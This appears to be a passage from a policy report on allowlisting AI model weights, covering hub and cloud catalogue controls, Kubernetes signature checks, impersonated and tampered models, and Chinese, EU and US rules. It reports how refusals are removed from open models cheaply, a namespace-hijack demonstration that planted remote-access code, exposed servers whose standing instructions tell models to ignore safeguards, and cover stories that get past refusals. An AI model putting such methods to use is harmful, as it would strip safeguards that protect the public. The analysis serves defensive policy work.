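Finally, the organisation copies the approved files to an internal store and configures its servers to load models only from there. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends such a copy for sensitive systems, so that later changes on the hub can't affect the model in use. Oxford warns against re-uploaded copies that nobody has separately validated. Following that advice would exclude the volunteer's 4-bit copy until somebody had checked it.

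Half of the respondents in JFrog's survey said that developers typically waited at least a week for approval of a new open-source software package, down from 68% a year earlier. The survey gives no equivalent figure for models, but approving one probably takes longer if reviewers test its behaviour properly.

### Blocking models at the hub and in the cloud

An organisation can block unapproved models before anyone downloads them. Hugging Face's *Network Security* describes a feature of its Enterprise Plus plan that makes everyone on a company's network log in. Administrators can then block particular publishers, repositories or types of content and list exceptions that are always allowed. They could build an allowlist by blocking all models and adding the approved ones as exceptions. But the rule doesn't cover other hubs or files that someone downloads at home and brings to work.

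Cloud platforms offer similar controls over their model catalogues. On Microsoft Azure, an administrator can approve publishers, exact model versions or both. The "Deny" setting blocks all other deployments from the catalogue, while "Audit" allows them but reports them as violations, similar to the trial mode that Sedgewick and colleagues recommend for software. A new rule takes at least 15 minutes to take effect. Names must match exactly, including capital letters, or Azure will block an approved model.

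In Google's version, an entry can cover less. According to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*, all catalogue models are available until the customer sets a rule. Each entry in the rule names one model and one action, such as deploying or fine-tuning it, so a company can let staff deploy a model without letting them fine-tune it there. It cannot approve a whole publisher with one entry, and a rule can have at most 500 entries.

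The rule also applies only to Google's catalogue, not to models in the customer's own registry. A team could fine-tune a model elsewhere, add it to the registry and deploy it even if the model is not on the approved list. Google Cloud marks suspicious models in the catalogue but still lets customers deploy them, so inclusion there does not amount to approval.

### Checking models on a server cluster

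Companies that run models on many servers often use Kubernetes, a system that starts programs across a group of machines. An administrator can add an admission check, which examines each request to start a program and refuses any that breaks the rules. For ordinary software, the request can include the program's hash, so the check can limit its approval to those exact files.

Checking software against an approved list before it runs often doesn't work for models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) compares four ways of delivering model weights in KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. Two of them package the model like ordinary software, and the cluster fetches exactly what the check approved. In the other two, a helper program downloads the weights after the check has finished. The check covers only the location of the files,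 so an attacker who controls that source can still replace them. Most deployments use one of these two download methods.

Kliukovkin proposes making the helper program verify the files itself. In tests with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, a plain download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again.

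These figures come from a single machine with nearby storage and cover only hashing. Checking a signature takes further steps that Kliukovkin didn't measure, although the time they take shouldn't grow with the size of the model. Kliukovkin also wrote the proposal, which the KServe community was still reviewing in July 2026. A separate Sigstore tool can already check model signatures on Kubernetes, but only for programs that somebody has marked for checking.

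A signature check has to reject unsigned models, because an attacker who can replace the weights can usually delete the signature too. It should also specify the model and version, so that an attacker can't substitute an older signed release. Kliukovkin's design checks the files only once, before the model starts, and another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards.

Some companies may adopt the delivery methods that an admission check can verify for their speed. With the faster of the two, a server that had already run the 140-gigabyte model could start another copy in about 12 seconds, compared with 41 minutes when it had to download the files again. The first delivery took about twice as long as a plain download, so the benefit depends on how often the server reuses the model.

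### Twenty entries for one model

An exact-file list grows quickly. Suppose a company approves one base model in five formats (the original weights and four quantised versions), and the developer has published four revisions of each. The list needs 5 × 4 = 20 entries, even if each entry covers a whole folder of files. If the company also approves three fine-tuned versions with the same formats and revisions, the list needs 4 × 20 = 80 entries.

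If an entry has exactly the same weights in a new format, the reviewers only have to confirm that the conversion was faithful, but a heavily quantised version needs its own safety tests. The company can shorten the list by removing old revisions, but any product that still depends on one will then fail the check.

In JFrog's survey, 53% of respondents named vetting outside components as one of the most time-consuming tasks in software supply chain security. Approving the publisher rather than each model replaces all 20 entries with one. Software suppliers make this easy. For example, Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* includes a ready-made rule for accepting only trusted publishers, with NVIDIA and Microsoft as examples.

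A rule that approves every model from a named publisher can let in untested releases. It can also fail if someone else takes over the publisher's name. Unit 42 found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Some models from deleted accounts were still available through Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues.

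The researchers registered one abandoned name for each catalogue and uploaded models containing remote-access code. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, the code gave them access to the machines hosting the models. They removed the code after the demonstration and reported no real attacks of this kind. Google has since begun scanning daily for abandoned models and blocking their deployment, but Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim.

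A list that approved these models by name would have accepted the replacements. Approving an exact version or using an internal copy would have prevented the switch. A company could choose which models to consider by publisher, then approve exact versions for production.

### Staff who bypass the list

Security companies use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that staff use without their IT department's knowledge or approval. In May 2025, Netskope, which monitors network traffic for its customers, found that people in 67% of organisations downloaded material from Hugging Face. On average, only 0.3% of users did so. In 34% of organisations, staff used programs for running language models on their own machines.

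These figures show where unapproved models might be in use, but organisations may have approved some of the downloads. Much shadow AI also involves no downloaded model. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports Netskope's later finding that 47% of people who used generative AI at work did so at least partly through personal accounts. Most of that activity probably involves commercial chatbots, which a list of approved weights does not control.

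Detection is incomplete as well. In JFrog's survey, 51% of respondents said their organisation scanned automatically for unauthorised AI, and 33% relied on manual audits. Another 11% had a policy but didn't enforce it. JFrog argues that long waits for approval encourage developers to bypass the process. This seems likely, although the survey didn't test it. JFrog and Netskope sell products that address these problems.

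### Impersonated and tampered models

An approved list works best when the deployer wants a genuine model and someone offers a fake. In May 2026, an account on Hugging Face impersonated OpenAI and copied the model card of the company's Privacy Filter almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

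HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that followed one of two simple patterns. The instructions told users to run an accompanying program. On Windows, it installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Nobody has established how many people ran the program. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical malicious code in six other repositories under a different account.

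A company that accepted models only from OpenAI's real account, or only exact versions it had already reviewed, would have blocked the fake. Someone who relied on popularity could easily have chosen it, and Oxford tells staff not to treat high download numbers as evidence of safety. The harmful code was in a program separate from the weights, so reviewers need to approve every file that comes with a model.

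JFrog counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, far more than the five that Düzgün found in 2026. JFrog's figure covers a whole year, so it may include models the site later removed. JFrog and Düzgün may also define "malicious" differently. JFrog points out that a list offers no protection if reviewers approve one of these models before anyone discovers what it does. Scans therefore have to continue after approval.

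No published study appears to compare harm in organisations with and without an approved list. JFrog's survey measures only how common the lists are, and just 3% of its respondents (about 45 people) said their organisation let anyone use any model. Even a larger survey that measured harm would be hard to interpret, because companies with strict lists probably take other security precautions too.

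## What have governments required of deployers and model modifiers?

Unlike an employer, a government can bind everyone who offers a service in its territory. China comes closest to a national provenance allowlist. It requires providers of many public AI services to file with the state, and it has an easier procedure for those that use a model already on file. The European Union places duties on people who modify models only when the modifications are very large. The United States has mostly restricted what its own agencies may buy, excluding models based on who made them.

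### China's filed models

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require services with "public opinion or social mobilization attributes" to complete a filing or registration procedure, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials evidently read the phrase broadly, since recent entries on the official list include a dictionary, a ride-hailing company's customer service and a provincial hospital's health assistant.

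In February 2024, a national standards committee called TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several of the affected companies had helped to draft. Under clause 6(a), a provider building on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks, "shall use a foundation model that has been filed" with the regulator. This requirement amounted to an allowlist for parent models.

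The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its provisions on model training and output don't repeat the clause. The standard is also recommended rather than mandatory, as the T in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, indicates. The American research centre that translated it considers it unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

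The filed-model condition is still part of the regulator's own procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) summarises a notice of 17 March 2026 from the Cyberspace Administration of China. An application that uses a filed model through an API, an interface through which one program calls another, registers with a local office. Other services covered by the Interim Measures need a full filing. So a firm can apparently now build on an unfiled model if it gets the resulting service through the full review itself.

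### Local registration or full filing

*The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, by Sabio, says that a firm's choice of route depends on whether it changes or controls the model. Sabio works for a company that sells help with these procedures, and local offices can interpret the rules differently, so the guide describes practice and is not a legal authority.

Local registration suits a firm that calls a filed model without changing it. The firm can write its own prompts and design the interface. It can probably connect the model to a collection of documents, though Sabio advises checking with the local office first. The firm still has to supply safety tests and controls for its own product. If its application succeeds, the firm receives a launch number.

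A firm generally needs a full filing if it fine-tunes, merges or distils a model. It also needs one if it hosts an open-weight model for the public itself, even with the original weights. Provincial officials review the application, and then national officials do. They examine the training data, the safety training, the model's answers and the controls around the service.

Requiring a full filing even for an unmodified model spares the regulator from having to check whether the weights have changed. An application's maker can't alter the weights while the filed developer runs the model on its own servers. Once a firm hosts the weights itself, a regulator would need hashes or an ancestry test to detect changes. Sabio's checklist for confirming that a model is on file includes neither. It relies on the exact model name, the filing number and written confirmation from the provider. A familiar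 brand name is not enough, because one company may have filed several versions separately.

The outcome for the four derivatives in the earlier example depends heavily on their use. If the hospital offered its fine-tuned model to patients online, it would need a full filing because it had changed the weights. It would have to document its training data, and the 2025 standard calls for separate consent from each person whose sensitive information appears in the data. If only the hospital's own doctors used the model, the system would generally not apply.

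A firm that hosted the volunteer's 4-bit copy, the stripped copy, or the tampered copy for the public would also need a full filing. But TC260 defines a service provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface. That definition doesn't seem to cover an account that only publishes weights for download or a person who runs a stripped copy at home.

### How quickly the list has grown

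MLex reports totals for the end of 2025 and the number of entries added that year. The 2024 totals are the difference between the two. Digital Policy Alert and Sabio report the later totals.

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The regulator accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and 40 a month in the first half of 2026, while registrations stayed at about 27 a month. More services have filed than registered, even though filing is harder, which suggests that many Chinese firms train, modify or host their own models.

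At the upload rate described earlier, Hugging Face would gain more new Qwen derivatives in six days than the total number of services China has filed. China's regulator doesn't need to keep up with these uploads, because most of the derivatives will never power a public service in China. A state that tried to review every published derivative would need to keep up with them all.

### What the Chinese tests examine

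The 2025 standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to contain none of 31 listed safety risks. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others. A model that refuses every difficult question would therefore fail.

The pass mark applies to "model-generated content", the standard's term for the model's direct output before any other processing. A provider that put a strong filter around a model stripped of its safeguards would still have to count the model's unfiltered output. This is useful for derivatives because it measures the part of the safeguards that modification is most likely to damage. The standard also calls for providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which is relevant to tampered copies, though finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

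The listed risks include political content as well as discrimination, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement, which regulators elsewhere would recognise. The translators of the 2024 document note that it includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history, which they describe as specific to China's tightly censored internet. A model could lose marks for an accurate, harmless answer about Chinese history.

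TC260 separately tells providers to pay attention to models that could write malicious software, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy themselves. These warnings are in the general provisions, not in the rule that sets the pass mark. A filing number is therefore evidence that a service passed a mix of safety and political tests, but readers can't tell from the number alone how it did on either.

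There seems to be no published measure of whether the system has reduced harm, and there is little evidence on evasion. Sabio lists common mistakes in applications, including calling an unfiled foreign model and describing a product as a simple API user when the company has fine-tuned or hosted the model itself. A national enforcement campaign in 2026 targeted missing filings and registrations, among other things. Both sources suggest that some firms don't comply, but they don't show how many.

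The system also has little effect on what Chinese developers release to the rest of the world. A filing in China places no duty on someone abroad who removes refusals from a model such as GLM-5.3.

### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly tried a broader measure with far less preparation. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. The advisory did not set out a test that a model could pass, and because every language model makes mistakes, on a literal reading it could have covered all of them.

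Founders and investors objected that small companies would have to wait for official permission before releasing anything. The minister responsible replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with one that dropped the need for permission and instead asked platforms to label unreliable models to warn users that the answers might be wrong.

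Two weeks were too short to learn anything about the rule's effect on safety. But the episode shows that a refuse-by-default rule needs published criteria and staff to process applications before it takes effect. China had a regulator with local offices and, within a few months of its rules taking effect, a document describing what to test.

### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, although some open-weight releases are exempt from part of this. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines.

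Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines normally treat a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the calculations needed is 6 × weights × tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. The threshold for a modifier to become a provider is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total, would take 2.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations by the same formula, which is one millionth of the threshold.

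Removing refusals can take far fewer than ten thousand examples, since ten were enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Editing the weights directly may require almost no training.

More expensive modifications also fall below the threshold. The edit to GLM-5.3 described earlier cost about $4,400. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, that budget buys 2,200 hours, or about 3.2 × 10²¹ calculations. When a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of a standard figure. The lowest standard figure is 10²³ calculations, and a third of that is about ten times what $4,400 would buy. For a model with systemic risk, the standard figure is 10²⁵, so the threshold is about a thousand times what $4,400 would buy.

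Under the test, removing nearly all of a model's refusals is therefore too small a change to matter, while a company that trained a model extensively on legal documents could exceed the threshold even if the refusals stayed intact. The amount of computation used is a reasonable guide to whether somebody has added capabilities but a very poor guide to whether they have removed safeguards. The Commission was trying to spare small developers from duties designed for large ones, and it expected few modifications to exceed the threshold at first.

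The guidelines open with a broader standard, a significant change in systemic risk, and treat the one-third figure as an indication of it. The Commission could in principle argue that removing a dangerous model's safeguards meets the broader standard, however little computation it takes. It would then have to find the person responsible, who may be anonymous and outside the EU. Other parts of the Act can still apply to the finished product, for example if a hospital builds a fine-tuned model into a medical system that counts as high-risk.

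### American procurement bans

The US government's main restriction applies to its own systems. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to remove any they had. The order became public in October. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order doesn't restrict private businesses or individuals.

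The order works as a blocklist, naming one source and leaving all others permitted. But it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so whether a product is banned can depend on its lineage. To comply, an agency has to find out whether any of its suppliers built on a DeepSeek model.

According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), most of the department's reasons for the order concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems, and prompts from government staff could reveal sensitive information. These are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's app, but they apply much less to a copy of its weights on an American server, which can run without sending anything to China. The department also says in the order that the models themselves may contain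 malicious software or other vulnerabilities, a risk that can remain wherever someone runs them.

The department encourages agencies to monitor network traffic for unusual activity until they have removed the products. Monitoring might reveal an employee using the app, but it would probably miss a renamed derivative running on an agency's own machines, because such a model doesn't have to contact DeepSeek. To find one, the agency would need accurate records from suppliers or the ancestry tests described earlier.

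Even a perfect test would leave some hard cases. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own model. The Llama versions were therefore built by a Chinese company from an American model's weights. A rule against Chinese developers would exclude them, but a rule against Chinese base models would allow them. NVIDIA's Nemotron models that descend from Qwen raise the opposite problem, because an American company built them from a Chinese model's weights.

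Agencies can apply for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue if they show, for instance, that removal would harm a critical task. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the public notice. The agencies may well have received the order earlier, but a small supplier that learned of it from the notice would have been too late to ask its customer to apply.

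Congress may go further than the DeepSeek order. A December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, has proposed the No Adversarial AI Act. According to Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the act would keep all AI models from countries classed as foreign adversaries out of federal systems. It would have covered the Qwen model that Reuters found on a federal website in September 2026, where it helped people search proposed regulations. The DeepSeek order doesn't mention Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

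### The House committees and "Know What Is Running"

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, based on a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. As the committees' chairmen explain in the foreword, a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and passed into other products without anyone disclosing where it came from. They argue that tracing those derivatives is much harder than locating telecommunications equipment.

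They have in mind the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies. A House committee warned about the companies' equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the investigation's case studies of three companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so there were no purchase records to search.

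Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, built its model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor's customers couldn't have compared the weights, because Anysphere doesn't publish them, and the model's name didn't indicate its origin.

These companies knew which models they were running. DoorDash could count its Chinese model families, and it estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately. In these cases, it was mainly customers and the government who didn't know. The committees call the cases illustrative, and because they cover only three large technology companies, they don't show whether smaller firms keep equally good records.

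*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for establishing where models come from and an AI bill of materials among the 12 recommendations in the committees' report. Both fit the heading of one group of recommendations, "Know What Is Running". The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, bar them from federal contract work, with a narrow waiver, and keep them out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

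The contract rule would depend on the record-keeping rules. Suppose a firm writes software for a federal agency and its engineers use Cursor. If the contract rule covered tools as well as finished products, the firm could break it unknowingly unless Anysphere, Cursor's maker, disclosed the parent model of Composer 2. A bill of materials would solve this problem only if suppliers had to fill it in truthfully and somebody checked some of the entries.

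The committees report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model hub over the previous year. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but with a share that large, a strict ban would probably affect many firms.

### A plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

Three people told Reuters in November 2026 that US administration officials had discussed a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without banning them. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

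China already requires a live service to display its model's name and filing or registration number in a prominent place, so users can see which approved model they are using. The American plan has a different purpose. Under it, users would learn only that a model had a Chinese origin, which might embarrass a company but wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the model.

A disclosure rule would also have to define when a derivative of a Chinese model no longer counts as Chinese. Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it describes as "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure. If the rule covered every model descended from Chinese weights, the company would have to disclose its use. If a large enough modification counted as creating a new model, the company might not have to, and regulators would need a threshold like the EU's. For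 a rule about ancestry, the first approach is simpler to apply and harder to evade.

Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones. Both statements can be true even if a Chinese model handles 80,000 customer interactions a day. A disclosure that named each model and its function would be more useful to customers than one that listed only countries.

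### Rules about origin and rules about safety

The American measures mostly sort models by where they come from, which can be a sensible way to deal with some risks. A foreign government might pressure a developer to insert a hidden behaviour that no test would find, and a country might not want its hospitals and power companies to depend on a rival's technology. Both concerns remain even if a model refuses harmful requests.

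But a model's origin reveals very little about what it will refuse to do. The House report lists how cheaply GLM-5.3's safeguards can be removed as one of the dangers of Chinese models, but the Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. Other concerns in the report could apply to a model from anywhere. For example, it cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which a tester can check for directly in any model.

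A stripped copy of Llama 3.3 shows how far the two kinds of rule can diverge:

| Rule | Who has to comply | Effect on a stripped copy of Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| China's full filing | Public services in mainland China | The service would probably fail the refusal tests |
| EU one-third test | People who modify general-purpose models | None, because stripping takes too little computation |
| US order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | None, because Meta made the original |
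| US disclosure plan | American companies, if adopted | None, because the original is American |

The federal framework for testing AI models, introduced in August 2026, has a similar gap because it exempts American open-weight models. Testing them would be valuable because capabilities usually survive modification, so one test of an original model's capabilities would give deployers information about thousands of its descendants.

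The exemption fits a wider policy of promoting American open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the two House chairmen want the government to give American developers access to federal computing power and to direct agencies to use their models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. More testing might slow the developers that these policies are meant to help, but it might also help them compete by making their models easier to trust.

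The chairmen also point to attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Rules on which models American companies deploy would not have stopped that attacker. Such rules are better suited to guarding against spying, sabotage and dependence, where the deployer is the potential victim.

### Could the United States license model weights?

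An American law that required permission to publish or run a model would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something until an official approves it.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a dispute over export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* in 2001, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that code was speech but allowed the government more room to regulate what the code did.

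Weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, while an algorithm produces weights and nobody can read billions of them for their meaning. That favours treating weights as a machine component. But researchers publish weights to share their findings, and a chatbot's answers are words that people want to receive. A court could protect the publication of weights and still let the government regulate some of their uses.

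The strength of the challenge would depend on the rule. A list for federal agencies is the safest, because the government has wide freedom to decide what it buys. A rule that hospitals may use only tested models resembles ordinary product regulation. A rule requiring a licence to publish weights is much more vulnerable, and a test with political content like China's would almost certainly fail.

Courts might also strike down a law that restricted models because of their national origin. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* in 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *TikTok v. Garland* in 2025, it upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied mainly on the risk that China could collect data on some 170 million American users. That reasoning would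 be hard to apply to Qwen weights on an American company's own server, since Alibaba receives no data from them.

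## Which harms would an allowlist reduce, and which would it miss?

An allowlist would probably protect deployers who want a sound model much better than it would stop people who want a harmful one. How much harm it prevented would depend on how much harm each group causes, which nobody has measured, and on the criteria for listing a model. A list based only on ancestry would admit the most dangerous derivatives.

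### The four derivatives under each rule

Suppose an organisation's list contains only the base model from the earlier example and the developer who made it. The four derivatives would fare as follows:

| Rule | Volunteer's 4-bit copy | Hospital's fine-tuned model | Stripped copy | Tampered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact file | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Publisher | Refused, unless the list includes the volunteer | Refused, unless the list includes the hospital | Refused | Refused, if the deployer checks the publisher's exact identity |
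| Lineage | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Lineage plus a checked record of changes | Admitted, if somebody can repeat the quantisation | Admitted, if it passes new refusal tests | Refused, because its card discloses the removal | Refused, unless a false record survives the check |

An exact-file rule blocks both harmful models, but it also blocks the volunteer's faithful copy and the hospital's model until somebody reviews them. It is the safest of these rules and probably the most work to maintain.

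A publisher rule depends on the publisher's judgement. If the organisation adds the hospital to its list, it accepts every model the hospital issues, including one whose refusals the hospital weakened without noticing. Well-known publishers also release models with little or no refusal training. Of the ten most-downloaded models that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored, seven are original releases from Mistral or from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. One of the seven reportedly powered criminal chatbots advertised on underground forums.

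A lineage rule does worst because it admits all four models, since their ancestry is genuine. It would still exclude a model with no recognised ancestor, such as the counterfeit Qwen2. Also requiring a checked record of changes excludes the stripped copy.

### People who want a model without refusals

An allowlist does little to stop someone from running the stripped copy at home. It is easier to enforce against businesses that offer such models to the public, but many of them already ignore the rules that apply to them. Lin and colleagues started from 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and narrowed them to 188 likely cases. They could identify the underlying models for 65 of these from settings pages, user discussions or network traffic, and 52 of the 65 used at least one uncensored open model. Of those 52, 25 used such a model commercially in breach of its licence.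 Breaking a licence is less serious than breaking a law, but this suggests that some operators would keep using a profitable model until someone made them stop.

The same applications give some idea of what people want from uncensored models. Of the 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Similarly, uploaders described 3,446 of the 11,598 models in the study as suited to sexual role-play and 413 as suited to offensive cybersecurity. Much of the sexual material is probably legal fiction for adults, though some of it describes child abuse.

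Stripped models seem to make up a small part of organised discussion of cybercrime. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models among 16,106 from three underground forums; 20 promoted applications and 12 explained how to build one. The researchers searched for the names of models they already knew, so they would have missed a seller who kept the model's name secret.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a much larger dataset of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. They found that most people there who adopt AI use mainstream products, and that the tools mainly help people who can already program, while beginners get more from ready-made scripts. They also think the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors is overstated, partly because newcomers value the company and status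 of a hacking community as much as the knowledge.

The study leaves out governments and serious organised crime. It also appeared in March 2026, before GLM-5.3, and its findings might not hold for a model that can build working exploits. But if most criminals already use mainstream models, a rule against unrecognised derivatives would take nothing away from them.

Somebody who did have to give up a stripped model for an ordinary one would face more refusals. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without refusing, compared with 23% for the ordinary ones. Those were plain requests, though, and a cover story can often get past an unmodified model, as it did with GLM-5.3. An impulsive user might give up after a few refusals, but a persistent one would probably find a way around them.

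### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, at least seven South Korean financial institutions suffered breaches that reportedly exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The number of customers affected varied widely, from about 25,000 at Shinhan Bank to 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

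The security company CrowdStrike linked the attacks it examined to one attacker, probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker used an open-source program that automates security testing, with DeepSeek v4.1-flash as its main model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that sell stolen Korean data.

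The published findings don't mention any stripped derivatives. The models all came from well-known developers, so a rule allowing models from those publishers would have admitted every one. An allowlist at the banks would have made no difference, because the attacker ran the models elsewhere.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China call the attacks an early warning. The attacks are good evidence that open models can help with serious crime, but they don't show that removing refusals makes the crime possible. It is also unclear how much the models made up for a lack of skill. South Korea's president said that AI now lets people hack easily without special expertise. But The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker asked Claude to draft a security researcher's CV, which suggests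 some training.

Deepwatch, a security company, describes another campaign that relied on recognised models. Suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators combined DeepSeek-v4-pro with Claude Code to attack targets including government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan.

Two campaigns are too few to show what attackers usually do, and investigators are more likely to learn about careless attackers. CrowdStrike could identify the models in the South Korean case because the attacker had left directories of files open to the internet. An attacker who ran a stripped model on a private machine would leave much less evidence.

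### Servers open to anyone

Some people who run open models leave their servers open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, has no built-in password check, and changing a single setting can make it reachable from outside. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

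Far fewer exposed Ollama servers are available at any one time than over a year. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 152,137 addresses in a year of scans, but only 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day. A machine can change its address, so the totals probably overstate the number of machines.

The owner of one of these servers may be careless rather than malicious, while a stranger uses the model to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense. If the owner ran only approved models, the stranger could still use them to write whatever spam or phishing messages those models would produce. Requiring a password would help more than changing the model.

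Nobody knows how many of the servers run stripped models. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, but a stripped copy of Llama would count as Llama in that ranking. It also found 201 hosts, or about one in 870, with standing instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a minimum because it could see only the instructions that servers exposed. Such instructions work without any change to the weights, so a list that checked only the weights would admit those models.

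A rule could reach some of these servers through the companies that host them, because a cloud company can shut down a customer's server but not a computer in somebody's home. In SentinelLABS's broad grouping, the largest cloud companies hosted 32% of the exposed machines, and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. Many of the rest were on smaller hosting services or on networks that the researchers couldn't classify.

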